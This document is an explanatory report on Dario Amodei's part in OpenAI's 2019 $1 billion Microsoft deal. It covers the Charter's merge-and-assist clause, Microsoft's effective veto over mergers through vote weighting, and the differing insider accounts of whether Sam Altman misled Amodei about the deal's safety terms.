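# Dario Amodei's part in OpenAI's 2019 Microsoft deal, and what its safety terms secured

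## OpenAI, Amodei and the Microsoft deal of 2019

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, a San Francisco artificial intelligence laboratory founded as a nonprofit less than four years earlier. Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival laboratory Anthropic, was then one of OpenAI's senior research leaders. According to later reporting, he pressed for safety terms in the deal and discovered, as it closed, that Microsoft had obtained a power to block mergers, which undercut the term he ranked first. How much can be concluded from that account depends largely on what OpenAI had already promised in public and on the unusual company it had built to take investors' money.

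### A nonprofit with a large computing bill

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a laboratory that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Elon Musk was the most prominent of its wealthy backers, who endowed it with $1 billion, according to *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019). Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

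OpenAI's research was expensive, mostly because of the computing. One of its best-known results was a team of five AI players that beat some of the world's top human players at the video game Dota 2. Kahn reported an estimate that the computing for it cost millions of dollars. OpenAI suspected that reaching AGI would require ever larger experiments on ever more servers. Google's laboratories and their corporate rivals did not have to pay market rates for server time, because their parent companies had their own clouds. Staff were expensive too. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million in 2016.

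For a while OpenAI relied on donated and discounted computing. In 2016 it was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million in committed funds, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The documents are a partial record, since they were exhibits meant to support Musk's claims. In August 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that he had negotiated a donation of computing from Microsoft worth $50 million over three years. In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers for the Dota 2 work. A Microsoft cloud executive called the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

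According to its own timeline, OpenAI realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. Microsoft's donation came to about $17 million a year. Musk, the biggest early donor, left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest. In the timeline, which it published later, during a dispute with Musk over its history, OpenAI adds that he had agreed in 2017 to a for-profit and then demanded majority equity and absolute control of it.

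### The Charter and its promise to stop competing

In April 2018, when it had not yet settled how to fund itself, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI on 18 April, described the Charter as a recent publication that governed how the organisation approached its mission. In it, OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", that it expects to need substantial resources, and that it must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

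In the most relevant passage, on long-term safety, OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

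The press now calls this the merge-and-assist clause, but the Charter does not mention a merger. It also does not specify who decides that a rival is value-aligned, who estimates the rival's chances, or what assistance would involve. Lending researchers, handing over computing power and merging one organisation into the other would all seem to fit the wording.

OpenAI itself nonetheless supported the merger reading. In March 2019, four months before the Microsoft announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that, as described in its Charter, it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors got reduced payouts or none. But OpenAI had never written a merger into the Charter, and its later post on planning for AGI returned to the milder verb, describing a clause about "assisting other organizations".

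The Charter is still public, and OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires its newly formed company to publish it. But Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that a newer set of OpenAI principles leaves out the Charter's promise to step aside.

### Amodei's posts

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. OpenAI's team update introducing him mentioned his work on speech recognition and a paper he had co-written, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about accidents in machine learning systems. An apparently unverified copy of his CV on the profile site Lessie AI lists him as team lead for AI safety, then research director, then vice president of research from December 2019 to December 2020. If those dates are right, he was research director when Microsoft invested and became vice president, the title most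 later accounts use, some months afterwards. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*, on a magazine report of February 2020, still calls him research director, so either the press was slow to update his title or the CV is slightly wrong.

His influence was larger than either title suggests. When he left, OpenAI (2020) said that he and Sutskever had jointly led its research direction. He led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models OpenAI was best known for before ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei* profile says he also ran several teams on long-term safety, which studied how to make AI systems interpretable and how to build human preferences into them. Amodei says on his own site that he co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. He was therefore responsible for much of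 the work that made OpenAI's models more powerful and more expensive, and for much of its safety research.

Amodei's part in the Charter is less well documented. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation that drew on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took at OpenAI, reports that he advocated the merge-and-assist clause. This is a second-hand account of one participant's own notes, and it does not show that he wrote the clause. OpenAI credits the Charter to feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation.

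### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money that donors could not supply. In a limited partnership (LP), a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money without managing it. The original nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. Most of the staff, about 100 people, moved to the new company. OpenAI's agreement still gave the limited partners approval rights over listed decisions.

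The company was "capped-profit" because it limited investors' returns, which for the first investors meant a cap of 100 times their stake. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap once that stake had returned $1 billion. If it returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each limited partner and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

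Several rules were meant to keep the nonprofit in charge. Its board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. The Charter was not itself a contract with investors, but every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The key passage appeared in a large purple box at the front of the agreement.

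At this point OpenAI still planned to work only on new AI technologies, not commercial products. It hoped to decide how to produce a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Some people reacted badly to the announcement. Irpan (2020) wrote *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* the day after the announcement but delayed publishing it because the subject was touchy and "lots of people were yelling".

OpenAI created its capped-profit company four months before Microsoft invested. The company, a partnership, already had other investors, including Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Accounts of the period sometimes treat the restructuring and the Microsoft investment as one event. Tech Brew, for example, describes the investment as what turned OpenAI into a capped-profit company.

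### The deal as announced

Under the deal announced in July, Microsoft would invest $1 billion, and its cloud service, Azure, would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The two companies would build new supercomputing technologies within Azure, and OpenAI would move its services there. Microsoft would also become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialisation. Microsoft (2019) wrote of commercialising "new AI technologies", whereas OpenAI (2019) wrote of licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", an early public sign of the term that excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights. OpenAI explained that it preferred licensing because selling a product, the obvious way to cover its costs, would have changed its focus. The language on safety was general. Nadella promised to keep safety "front and center", and Microsoft's release referred to shared principles on ethics and trust. Neither company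 mentioned the promise to stop competing or approval rights for investors.

Two days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, answered questions from Kahn. He said Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not taken. He also said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would not license one if that went against the mission. OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's profit cap. The court papers have since shown that Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion dollars.

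### Why Microsoft wanted it

Eighteen months earlier, Microsoft's leaders had been close to losing interest in OpenAI. In January 2018 emails described by GeekWire, chief technology officer Kevin Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips that train AI models), and the head of AI research said he had seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI on a visit.

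*Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email exchange of 12 June 2019 between Nadella and Scott (2019), shows that Google's progress changed Scott's mind. The exchange became public through the antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" while the leading laboratories competed at game-playing stunts. He was alarmed that they had since applied the same infrastructure to language. His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even with Google's template to copy, Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, which gave it a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott could see the effect in Gmail's auto-complete and in Google Search, where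 one question-answering measure had risen by 10 percentage points. He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

Nadella copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, commenting that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024) credits the exchange with kick-starting Microsoft's AI investment. The legible parts do not mention safety, but most of the four pages are blacked out, so this is weak evidence that the exchange left it out.

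Bill Gates, who also received Scott's email, wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Nadella later testified that he and Scott drove the decision, having concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. On 14 July, eight days before the announcement, Hood wrote that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return.

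### From the deal to the departures

OpenAI's reluctance to sell products lasted less than a year after the deal. The company introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon after launched its first commercial product, an interface that let outside developers use its models. In September, Microsoft was reported to have taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

Amodei announced his departure to staff in December. OpenAI told the public that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", and did not mention Microsoft. The project was Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), the group left in part because they thought OpenAI under Altman was becoming too focused on commercial products and giving less weight to safety research.

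The main dates run as follows.

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes the Charter.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces the capped-profit company.
- 12 June 2019: Scott writes to Nadella and Gates about Google's lead. An internal OpenAI memo from the same month lists approval rights for Microsoft, over mergers among other things.
- 22 July 2019: Microsoft and OpenAI announce the $1 billion investment.
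- December 2019: Amodei becomes vice president of research, if the copy of his CV is accurate.
- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, and its first commercial product follows soon after.
- September 2020: news of Microsoft's exclusive GPT-3 licence comes out.
- 29 December 2020: OpenAI announces that Amodei is leaving.

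## What insiders say Amodei asked for

When Microsoft and OpenAI announced their deal in July 2019, neither company mentioned a dispute inside OpenAI over its terms. The fullest account of such a dispute is a New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026. Karen Hao gave a different version in a 2025 book, and The Atlantic published a third. In all three, Amodei came to believe that Altman had misled him about the deal, but the accounts differ on which terms were at stake and when he found out. Amodei has spoken publicly about the deal only briefly.

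### The ranked list

*OpenAI #16*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, includes the New Yorker's passage on the deal. According to the passage, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, the Charter's promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. When he raised it with Altman, Altman denied that it existed. Amodei pointed to the wording and read it aloud, and eventually made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. The article adds that Altman does not remember this.

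Much of the story probably comes from the notes Amodei kept at OpenAI. Tech Brew cites them for his support of the clause, and the New Yorker cites them for his later clashes with Altman. But the New Yorker presents the most quoted line, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", as something Amodei "recalled", so he may have said it years afterwards.

The 80% figure shows how much the clause mattered to Amodei. It can't be a share of the Charter's text, because the clause is only one passage, and OpenAI could have helped a rival without merging with it. Still, OpenAI had publicly interpreted the clause as covering a merger, and a veto would let Microsoft stop one.

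The claim that the contract had a merger provision is easier to check than the claim that Altman agreed to the top demand. The contract's text would settle the first, and an internal OpenAI memo from the same month also bears on it. For the second, the passage does not mention anything Altman signed or wrote. At least one other person witnessed the confrontation, an unnamed colleague who confirmed the provision.

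Even if the confrontation happened as described, it does not prove that Altman lied. He may have known about the provision and denied it, or he may have agreed to Amodei's demand in good faith and then not read a late draft closely enough to notice that it broke his promise. Amodei's need to bring in a colleague fits both explanations. Much depends on who added the provision and when Altman first saw it, which the passage does not cover.

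### Mergers or access to the technology

Karen Hao instead writes in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that Amodei's group was stunned to learn, after the signing, what Altman had promised Microsoft access to. They feared that these commitments would make it hard to stop the release of an unsafe model. Hao returns to the deal in the tenth chapter, *Gods and Demons*, to explain the split that led to Anthropic. By her account, Amodei took the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation very seriously, and he counted Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal" among the behaviours that could put humanity at risk. Another was Altman's apparent habit of winning people's agreement by misleading them with what they wanted to hear, which they discovered too late.

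That habit, if Altman had it, would explain the New Yorker's story well. But the two accounts concern different dangers. A merger veto would matter only if a rival came close to AGI and OpenAI wanted to join it, which seemed a distant prospect to most people in 2019. Microsoft's access to the technology would matter as soon as OpenAI had a model it considered unsafe to release, because if Microsoft already had a right to that model, OpenAI's caution might not be enough to keep it off the market.

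Hao's account is also hard to reconcile with Greg Brockman's statement, just after the announcement, that OpenAI was not obliged to license any particular technology. Brockman may have described the deal too favourably, or the group may have feared things the contract did not allow. Which explanation is right depends on the scope of the licence.

The accounts may differ on timing because they describe two separate discoveries. Amodei may have found the merger provision in June, and his colleagues may have learned about the access promises some weeks later. The accounts may also describe the same discovery, because after six years people can easily confuse the closing of a deal with its aftermath.

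If Amodei knew about the veto in June, he had up to seven weeks to fight it before the 22 July announcement. If he and his group learned the terms only after the signing, they had little to bargain with except the threat to resign. He stayed at OpenAI for almost a year and a half after the deal. None of the accounts reports that he asked Altman to remove the provision, or that anyone took his objection to Microsoft.

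The merge-and-assist clause is the only demand on Amodei's list that thezvi's extracts or Tech Brew's summary mentions. The extracts are highlights from an article of some 18,000 words, so the full article may name others. Amodei may also have asked for some control over releases, since the fear Hao describes concerns that control, but this is only a guess because Hao's account is not about the list. It is unknown how many demands he made or whether Altman accepted any of the others.

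### Whether the demands reached Microsoft

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (September 2026) described controversial proposals that had reportedly deepened tensions at OpenAI before Amodei left, including a plan to seek funding from rival governments. It credited the story to The Atlantic.

According to *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's Chinese-language summary of the same Atlantic report, Amodei suspected that Altman had never really put his safety terms to Microsoft during the negotiations, while telling him that Microsoft had refused them.

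If Amodei was right, the deal's safety terms failed inside OpenAI before Microsoft could consider them, which would change who was responsible for the outcome. The New Yorker's story might lead readers to think Microsoft forced OpenAI to give up its principles, but in the Atlantic's version Microsoft may never have known what Amodei wanted. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a summary of the magazine's report of a suspicion. Microsoft's negotiators could confirm or refute it by describing the terms they saw, but the summary doesn't cite any of them.

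The Atlantic's version is also slightly hard to reconcile with the New Yorker's, in which Altman agreed to the most important demand, merge-and-assist. Both could be true if Altman accepted that demand and reported that Microsoft had refused some of the others. If he said that Microsoft had refused merge-and-assist too, Amodei would already have known that the clause was at risk, and the provision he found in June should have surprised him less.

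Whether or not the suspicion was correct, it suggests that Amodei did not negotiate the deal's safety terms with Microsoft himself, as people sometimes say he did. If he had, he would have known whether Altman had raised them. Instead he depended on what Altman told him. The New Yorker's account supports this, since Amodei presented his list to Altman and complained to Altman when he found the provision. The lack of transparency Hao mentions would also be an odd complaint from someone who had taken part in the talks.

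On the evidence so far, Amodei bargained with his own chief executive, so "negotiator" is misleading if it suggests that he bargained with Microsoft on OpenAI's behalf. None of these accounts describes him meeting with Microsoft about the deal, though he may have done so, since he was a senior research leader and Microsoft was buying into his research.

Amodei had seen at least the part of the deal's text with the merger provision, because he read it out. He also had unusual leverage over Altman, because he led the work on GPT-2 and OpenAI's language models had drawn Microsoft to invest. If he had threatened to leave in June 2019, he might have endangered the whole investment, but no such threat appears in the accounts.

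### The deal and his departure

Amodei has denied that he left OpenAI because of the deal. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* records his answer when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in November 2024 why he had left. Amodei said people claimed that he and his colleagues had left because they didn't like the deal with Microsoft, and he called this "False". He added that there had been a lot of discussion, and "a lot of questions about exactly how we do the deal with Microsoft".

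He also rejected the idea that they had left because they disliked commercialisation. They had built GPT-3, and he had helped commercialise it. He disagreed about how to do it. He wanted a cautious and honest path to powerful AI, with safety as more than something a company says to help with recruiting. He called arguing with someone else's vision "incredibly unproductive" and thought it better to leave with trusted people and pursue one's own.

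Amodei told Fridman that he had not left over the deal, but he did not say that he had been happy with its terms or that Altman had been honest with him about them. He also made clear that he did not want to discuss other people's visions. One might think that they were dishonest, he said, and one might be right or wrong.

Amodei was blunter on the Big Technology Podcast. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. Although he led the GPT-3 project, he came to see that the people at the top made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and release strategies. He said it could not work to serve someone "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person". The Decoder's report does not connect this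 remark to Microsoft.

Together, the two interviews suggest a way to reconcile Amodei's denial with the New Yorker's story. He could have supported taking Microsoft's money, objected to particular terms, and concluded from Altman's handling of them that he could not trust Altman. The deal would then have contributed to his departure without being the reason for it. Hao's description of his general outlook supports this reading. She writes that he favoured accelerating AI development while holding back its adoption. Someone with that view would want Microsoft's computing power but worry about what Microsoft could do with the results.

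The New Yorker, again citing Amodei's notes, describes a meeting some months after the June confrontation. Altman summoned Amodei and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy at OpenAI, and accused them of plotting a coup, saying a senior executive had told him so. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied saying anything of the kind. According to a person briefed on the exchange, Altman then denied having made the claim, and Daniela replied that he had just made it. Altman says he accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

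Keach Hagey, who wrote a biography of Altman, found plenty of evidence that the safety concerns behind the split were real, but also a long history of slights and power struggles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. Many of these involved Brockman. Amodei apparently tried to minimize Brockman's influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also felt that he was not getting the recognition he deserved, and his colleagues left him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

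Hagey's reporting does not contradict the story of the ranked list, since Amodei could have resented missing a meeting with Obama and still been right about the contract. But it makes it harder to treat the Microsoft deal as the turning point. The Decoder's timeline of the split starts with differences between Amodei and Brockman in 2016, followed by Amodei's loss of trust in parts of the leadership in 2017 and 2018, before the 2019 deal. The timeline has no entry for the deal, although a short summary could easily have left it out.

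### How reliable the witnesses are

Amodei took his notes while he worked at OpenAI, when he had no rival company to promote. Those from June 2019 are therefore better evidence of what he believed at the time than anything he has said since. But they record only his side of a dispute. He chose what to write down, and he was already at odds with some of the people he was writing about.

His later recollections deserve more caution. Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI, and Hao writes that it embraced a reputation as the principled company and OpenAI as the reckless one. A story in which Altman agrees to a safety promise and then lets Microsoft undercut it suits Anthropic well. Hao also observes that, after the split, more and more people in the AI safety camp came to view Altman as negatively as possible, which would affect anyone's memory of 2019. Amodei has also become more openly hostile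 to Altman. When OpenAI took a Pentagon contract in 2026 that Anthropic had walked away from, he reportedly called Altman "mendacious" in an internal message and described a pattern he had often seen in him.

According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, some people in the industry see Amodei as a visionary and a safety-minded leader, while others see him as a "control-oriented" doomer who wants to shape AI to his liking and shut out the competition. His memory for small details is about as imprecise as most people's. He told Fridman that he had been vice president of research for a couple of years, but the copy of his CV on Lessie AI lists one year.

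Altman has an even more obvious interest in the story, and his answer to it is weak. He says he doesn't remember the confrontation, which is different from denying it. He disputed the account of the coup accusation by giving his own version of what he had said, and he might have done the same here if he thought Amodei had invented the scene. But he could also have forgotten one argument about one clause after almost seven years, especially if he didn't think the clause was very important.

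Farrow and Marantz appear to have been careful reporters. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview about their article, they say they spoke with more than a hundred people close to Altman, and with Altman himself more than a dozen times. Farrow also spent months investigating damaging claims that rivals were spreading about Altman's private life, and found no evidence for them. This shows that the two were willing to drop a story that hurt Altman, but also that his competitors readily supply such stories, and Amodei is a competitor. Even thezvi, whose author thinks it obvious that Altman can't be trusted, found the article mostly fair but complained that parts of it were framed to make things look suspicious.

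The reporters base their case on an accumulation of incidents and do not claim to have found a single decisive proof of dishonesty. The incidents come from two sets of documents: Amodei's notes and the memos that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, compiled before the board fired Altman in 2023. According to the article, Amodei and Sutskever were never close friends but reached similar conclusions. This supports the general charge that Altman told people different things. It adds little support to the account of June 2019, because Sutskever does not describe the merger provision or the argument about it in the published extracts. He is also no longer a neutral party, since he too went on to found his own AI company, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions.

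The article describes another case in which private notes and official records at OpenAI conflict. Holden Karnofsky, a board member and Amodei's brother-in-law, objected to the creation of the capped-profit company because he thought it severely undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention, which OpenAI says several employees remember. Neither kind of record can be assumed to be always accurate.

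The accounts from the New Yorker, Hao and The Atlantic also may not be independent, because all three could come from the same small group. Only a few people at OpenAI knew what Amodei had asked for and what Altman had told him, and most of those who sympathised with Amodei later joined him at Anthropic. The merger provision, however, was part of a written agreement, so other people's documents can confirm it without relying on anyone's memory of the argument.

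## What the documents show about Microsoft's power to block a merger

An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 confirms one part of Amodei's story, that Microsoft had obtained a say over mergers. It became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to GeekWire, the memo shows that Microsoft's investment gave it a say over a list of "Major Decisions". OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to merge with another company, dissolve itself, reorganise or pay money out to its partners.

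The partnership agreement required a majority of the limited partners to approve each Major Decision, with votes weighted by the money each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, which gave it what GeekWire calls an effective veto.

### What the memo confirms

The memo dates from the month when, according to the New Yorker, Amodei found the provision and read it aloud to Altman. It also shows that someone at OpenAI understood the approval rights well enough to write them down before the deal was public. The memo is better evidence than a recollection because it predates the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, so its author had no stake in it. The exhibits are only a partial record, but that does not cast doubt on the provision itself.

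The memo can't establish that Altman agreed to protect the merge-and-assist clause, or that he denied the provision when Amodei confronted him. GeekWire doesn't name the memo's author or readers, so Altman may never have seen it.

The memo also does not show whether the provision was added late. In the New Yorker passage that thezvi reproduces, Amodei discovers as the deal is closing that it "had been added". But the agreement that OpenAI's first investors signed could already have included an approval right for all limited partners. If so, Microsoft's investment gave it a veto under the existing terms.

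That possibility gives Altman a partial defence. If the clause referred only to limited partners in general, he could have sincerely denied that the contract let Microsoft block mergers, because a reader would have to combine the clause with the list of contributions to see that it did. But Altman knew how much Microsoft was investing and could have worked this out. GeekWire quotes only the words "Major Decisions" from the memo, so its report doesn't show whether the clause named Microsoft.

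### Counting the votes

Limited partners' votes were proportional to their investments, and the partners other than Microsoft had 15% between them. A merger needed more than 50%, so they could not have approved one without Microsoft. Microsoft could approve a Major Decision on the limited partners' behalf without the others, which meant their votes made no difference. But it could not have forced a merger on OpenAI, because the nonprofit's board controlled the company.

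If the 85% represents Microsoft's $1 billion, the limited partners had contributed about $1.176 billion in total, including about $176 million from the others. These two amounts are calculated, not reported. Microsoft would have kept its veto as long as its share was at least half, because the other partners could not have formed a majority without it.

| Microsoft's money | Other partners' money | Microsoft's share | Could the others approve a merger without Microsoft? |
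| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $176 million | 85% | No |
| $2 billion | $176 million | 92% | No |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% | No |
| $1 billion | $1.1 billion | 48% | Yes, if nearly all of them agreed |

So the other partners would have needed to invest more than $1 billion in total, over five and a half times what they apparently invested. Even then, Microsoft would have needed very few allies to block a merger.

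AIChief's *Musk's Lawyers' Ill-Advised Attack on Microsoft's Decision Rights*, a short summary of a report by The Verge, gives a different figure from testimony in the case. It puts Microsoft's contribution at over 90% of OpenAI's "foundational investments", but does not give a date or explain what the figure counts. It may include later money. If the other partners' total had stayed at $176 million, Microsoft would have passed 90% once it had invested about $1.59 billion. Using its option to invest a second billion would have been enough, and in March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Microsoft had a veto on either figure, but 85% is the better one for 2019 because GeekWire connects it to the voting rule.

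The voting rule also makes one of OpenAI's public statements look incomplete. Greg Brockman answered that Microsoft's stake was not a majority. That may well have been true of ownership, since employees had stakes without contributing comparable sums. But the vote on a merger depended on money contributed, and by that measure Microsoft had a very large majority. A reader in 2019 would reasonably have concluded from his answer that Microsoft could not block anything by itself.

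### Stopping, helping and merging

Amodei's estimate that the provision betrayed 80% of the Charter is harder to check than the vote. OpenAI had offered to stop competing with a safer rival, to assist it and to merge with it, and the veto affected each of these commitments very differently.

OpenAI could have stopped competing by halting a model's training or not releasing it. Neither appears among the Major Decisions that GeekWire lists, and Fortune (2025) reports that investors had no voting rights over OpenAI's management decisions. Microsoft therefore could not have used its vote to keep OpenAI competing, unless OpenAI tried to shut down completely, because dissolving the company needed the partners' approval.

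Microsoft's veto would mostly not have applied to assisting a rival either, since OpenAI could have lent researchers or shared its safety work without changing its structure. But Tech Brew describes the promise as one to donate OpenAI's resources to the rival, and a large enough donation would effectively be a merger. If OpenAI had handed over its staff and models, Microsoft could have argued that this was a change of structure and needed its consent. The list of Major Decisions may also have been longer than the examples GeekWire gives. Since OpenAI was moving its computing to Azure, lending computing power to a rival might have required Microsoft's cooperation even without a veto.

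A merger is the only one of these steps that the veto clearly covered. So OpenAI could still have kept the Charter's written promise in full, but it could no longer carry out its public offer to merge without Microsoft's consent.

Amodei's figure can be defended on practical grounds. A company that stops competing but stays independent keeps its staff, models and investors, so it can start again as soon as its rival runs into trouble or its own leadership changes. A merger is difficult to reverse, and it puts both teams under the same safety decisions. Someone who thinks only a merger would end a race could believe that the veto removed most of the Charter's value.

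However, a pause would allow time for precautions even without a merger, and it could begin much sooner because two companies would not need to agree on terms first. The provision also left OpenAI's stated duty to humanity in place. The 80% figure overstates how much of the Charter the veto disabled, unless the rest had little value without the option to merge.

### Whether the promise bound anyone

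Probably no one could have forced OpenAI to keep the promise in the first place, because the Charter's terms were so loose that an outsider would have struggled to prove a breach.

OpenAI gave the Charter priority in its agreements with the first investors, and it was still using similar language four years later. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs one of its shell companies, begins with a notice that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" and that the company may never make one. Aestas is not the partnership in which Microsoft voted in 2019, so its agreement is evidence of OpenAI's usual approach but not of Microsoft's exact terms.

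A notice like this would help OpenAI against an investor who complained that it had sacrificed profits to its mission, but it might not override a vote. A limited partner who refused to approve a merger would be withholding consent, not demanding a profit. OpenAI could have replied that Microsoft had accepted that the Charter came first, and so could not block a merger that the Charter called for. The outcome would depend on the wording of the 2019 agreement, and the Musk case did not test the question.

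There is also little sign that the promise has influenced OpenAI. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid rise towards artificial superintelligence. The New Yorker, in a passage thezvi quotes, comments that under the Charter this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing and start working with others. OpenAI carried on competing, though this was not a clear breach, since Altman had not said that a suitable rival was close to AGI. But Tech Brew reports that, according to insiders, the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

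Even without the Microsoft deal, OpenAI could probably have ignored the Charter clause that Amodei wanted to protect. But Microsoft's veto meant that even a board that sincerely wanted to merge with a safer rival would have needed Microsoft's permission.

### Ordinary terms for an unusual company

Microsoft can argue that its approval rights were ordinary. Investors with large stakes in a company they do not manage commonly ask for a say over mergers, dissolutions and payouts, because those decisions can destroy the value of their investment. AIChief reports that Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified that all the limited partners had significant decision-making authority. His testimony fits the voting rule and suggests that OpenAI did not create the rights specially for Microsoft.

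OpenAI had warned that a merger under the Charter might leave investors with little or nothing, but an ordinary vote on mergers protects investors against that outcome. The agreement could have exempted mergers under the Charter and kept the vote for all others, but GeekWire does not mention an exemption. If there was none, the omission need not have been a deliberate attempt to defeat the Charter, because a lawyer using standard terms would have produced the same result.

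Microsoft also stood to lose more from a merger than the return on its stake. In her July 2019 email, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, doubted that the profit cap was much of a constraint and left it as "Sam's call on his cap". If Microsoft had the same cap as OpenAI's first investors, it could have earned up to $100 billion on its first $1 billion. But Hood expected more from Azure, where the cap did not apply. Microsoft could have lost that revenue if OpenAI had merged into a rival that used Google's or Amazon's cloud, so it had a strong commercial reason to vote against such a merger.

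Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified at the trial that Microsoft invested without expecting profits, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. His testimony is hard to reconcile with Hood's email unless he meant only profits from the stake itself.

Microsoft has also stressed that it did not run OpenAI. It had no board seat, and Wetter testified that it had "zero voting rights". Waters (2026) reports in *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* that Satya Nadella testified that the agreements gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, and Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. This supports Nadella's testimony, because an investor that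 controlled OpenAI would have known earlier.

An investor with no say in how a company is run can still have the power to block particular transactions. Microsoft's statements about control are a good answer to the charge that it managed OpenAI, but they do not answer Amodei's narrower complaint about mergers.

### The approval rights in practice

Microsoft's approval rights mattered most visibly when OpenAI reorganised. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would end its capped-profit structure. It planned to turn the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Wetter testified in a deposition that Microsoft's rights over Major Decisions covered this recapitalization.

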